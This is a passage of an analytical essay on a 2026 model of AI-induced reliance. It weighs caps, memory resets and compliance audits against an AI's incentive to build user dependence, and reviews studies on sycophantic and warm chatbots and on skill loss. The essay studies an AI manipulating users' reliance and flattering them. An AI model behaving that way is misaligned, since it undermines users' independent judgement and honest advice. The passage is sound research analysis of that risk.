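If each round is worth at most 1 point and γ is 0.95, all future rounds together are worth at most 20 points. A 2% cap limits the loss to 8 of those points. A 5% cap gives a limit of 20, which is uninformative because she could not lose more than that anyway. The limit is loose because following one bad recommendation can spoil many later rounds. When every round is a fresh choice, as with the hard and easy tasks, a 5% cap limits the loss to 5%. Even with a cap, the AI has an incentive to build reliance up to it, and the cap restricts good advice as much as bad.

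A periodic reset removes the incentive to build reliance if sessions are short enough, but it doesn't stop an AI that builds reliance anyway. In a 15-round session with the same η, such an AI could raise ε from 0% to 13%, or from 50% to 57% for a user who was already trusting.

Wiping the AI's memory, which is how the paper describes the reset, may not change ε, because ε describes the person. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed personal problems with an AI 12 times over three weeks, with the chat history erased after every conversation. Those who talked to a flattering or neutral AI still felt increasingly understood by it. An organization might instead have to keep people away from the AI until their reliance fades, and nobody knows how long that would take.

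None of these safeguards undoes what has already happened. Suppose the AI recommends in every round that someone sell a family house she could never buy back. Resetting her reliance on the AI after she sells would not return the house. If its influence is capped at 10%, she has a 90% chance of rejecting the recommendation each round, but the chance that she still owns the house falls to 48% (0.9⁷) after seven rounds and 12% after 20.

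### The assumption about rejected advice

All these results assume that a person who does not follow a message acts as if she had not read it. The model's equations thus include the weak premise of the simple argument for oracles.

The following numbers are an illustration and not a result of the paper. Suppose a person makes 100 estimates, and the AI's figure is always 10 points above her own. She adopts 20 of its figures and rejects 80, but the rejected ones keep a weight of 0.1. The 20 adopted figures move her estimates by 10 points each and the 80 rejected ones by 1 point each, for an average of 2.8 points. As a share of the distance to the advice,

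average pull = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

An auditor who counted only how often she followed the advice would report 0.2 and miss 0.08. The table shows the same calculation for other compliance rates.

| Share of advice followed | Average pull | Pull that a measure of compliance misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.145 | 0.095 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.02 |

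The error is largest when people reject nearly everything, which is when an auditor would be most likely to conclude that the AI has little influence. The gap could also be wider than the table suggests, because people may reject mainly the advice that is furthest from their own view. If the 20 adopted figures were each 5 points from her own and the 80 rejected ones were each 20 points away, the adopted advice would move her estimates by 100 points in total and the rejected advice by 160.

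The effect of a cap therefore depends on how an organization enforces it. If it steps in when people follow more than 5% of the advice, the average pull could still be 0.145. If it shows people the advice in only one case in 20, the pull cannot exceed 0.05, apart from any carryover to the other cases.

The missing 0.08 measures only movement, which isn't necessarily harmful and may even help, as with the forecasters. It may also make no difference to a choice between two tasks, because someone who leans slightly more toward the easy task can still choose the hard one.

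Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out people who use a message without obeying it. A driver, for example, might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. A supplement to the paper shows that a person who can use messages this way can guarantee herself at least as good a result as someone who can't, because she could still choose a plan that ignores them. The theorem that free information never hurts rests on the same reasoning. Both results assume that a person can choose to ignore a message, but residual influence is involuntary.

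A simple fix would be to assume that a rejected message still changes what the person does in some fixed share of rounds. Much of the paper's reasoning would probably still hold, but the AI's influence would fade toward that share instead of zero, and resetting compliance to zero would not make the person fully independent.

### Other things the model leaves out

The model represents reliance as a single number, although someone may follow an AI's travel directions without question but ignore its medical advice. Oberman calls the number a caricature and expects the results to hold under other rules, as long as reliance grows more slowly near its maximum and fades with disuse.

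Reliance can also fall with use, but in the model it falls only through fading. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, people who rated their own skills highly accepted less of the AI's advice as the decisions went on, even though it was always sound. Feedback can lower reliance too, as it did for the students whose assistant was always wrong. A model in which bad advice never reduces the adviser's influence is suitable for studying the worst case but may exaggerate that influence in the typical case.

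In the model from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people learn how far to trust an AI partly by watching their colleagues, so one person's unchecked acceptance can encourage another's. A separate cap or reset for each user would not address this.

Oberman also assumes that the person's unaided ability stays constant, and notes that neither a cap nor a reset would restore lost skills. The endoscopists in Poland may have lost some of their skill. Such effects can appear quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that, in experiments with 1,222 people, those who lost access to an AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never used it.

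*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model that includes this loss. In the model, people gain skill by doing tasks themselves, lose it by delegating, and delegate more when the AI outperforms them. Skill runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a learner with a skill of 0.4 initially delegates 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Her results improve immediately. But with the paper's standard settings, she eventually delegates nearly everything and her results stay near the AI's level, whereas practice alone would have brought her skill close to 1. With a higher starting skill or less initial delegation, she could have ended up doing nearly everything herself.

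The AI in this model has no incentive to build reliance, so removing such an incentive would not prevent the outcome. A better AI makes the outcome more likely, because people take longer to outperform the AI. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible and have not fitted it to data on real people.

Finally, Oberman assumes that people's goals stay the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found signs that goals can change. The researchers adjusted an AI to be either warm and personal or cold and formal, and 2,028 British adults talked to a version of it every weekday for four weeks. Those who had the warmer versions ended up wanting AI companionship about 6 points more on a 100-point scale. A person whose wishes have changed may follow advice she would once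 have rejected and feel that she is deciding freely.

### Evidence on how fast reliance grows and fades

There seem to be no published replies to Oberman's August 2026 paper and no published estimates of its η or δ. The paper's numbers are assumptions chosen to show that the incentive can arise. A few longer experiments give some idea of whether reliance grows with use.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to talk with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants reported taking slightly more of its advice with each session, an increase of about 0.08 standard deviations. The increase was not significantly faster when the AI remembered earlier conversations, which is another reason to doubt that wiping an AI's memory would undo its influence on users.

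In a longer, three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering AI made people more willing to act on its advice than a neutral one did, but this willingness did not increase over time. Flattery clearly fits the model's category of reliance-building messages, so the model would predict an increase, at least until fading offset it. Flattery may instead have an immediate effect that does not accumulate.

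In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer AI raised a measure of reliance by 2.7 points out of 100 compared with the colder one. The topic had a larger effect, with people who discussed emotional subjects scoring 7.2 points higher than those who discussed politics in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. The measure combined acting on the AI's advice with wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, so it does not correspond exactly to ε.

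The model's other key assumption, that reliance raises approval, has mixed support. Participants in the five-day experiment rated the AI as more useful over time and reported taking more of its advice, though familiarity could explain both changes. In the three-week experiment, ratings of the AI's helpfulness did not rise.

There is even less evidence about whether the influence fades. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies measure reliance immediately after people use an AI. Kirk and colleagues contacted a separate group a month after a single conversation and found that the AI's warmth had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship. The effect may have faded, or one conversation may have had no effect in the first place.

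Records of ordinary use do not settle the question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes real conversations with chatbots, argues that repeated instances of disempowerment add up, but it mainly measures the potential for disempowerment, not whether it happened. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows people for a year after an experiment in which some used AI for five weeks. A year is long enough to see an effect fade, but the study's main outcome is problematic use, not how much advice people follow.

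Researchers could estimate δ by giving people an AI for several weeks, taking it away and then returning it. If people followed 40% of its advice at the end of the first period and 30% when they got it back ten days later, reliance would have faded by about 2.8% per day. Randomizing the length of the break would help separate fading from other changes. If participants gave numerical estimates, the same study could also measure how far their answers moved toward advice they rejected.
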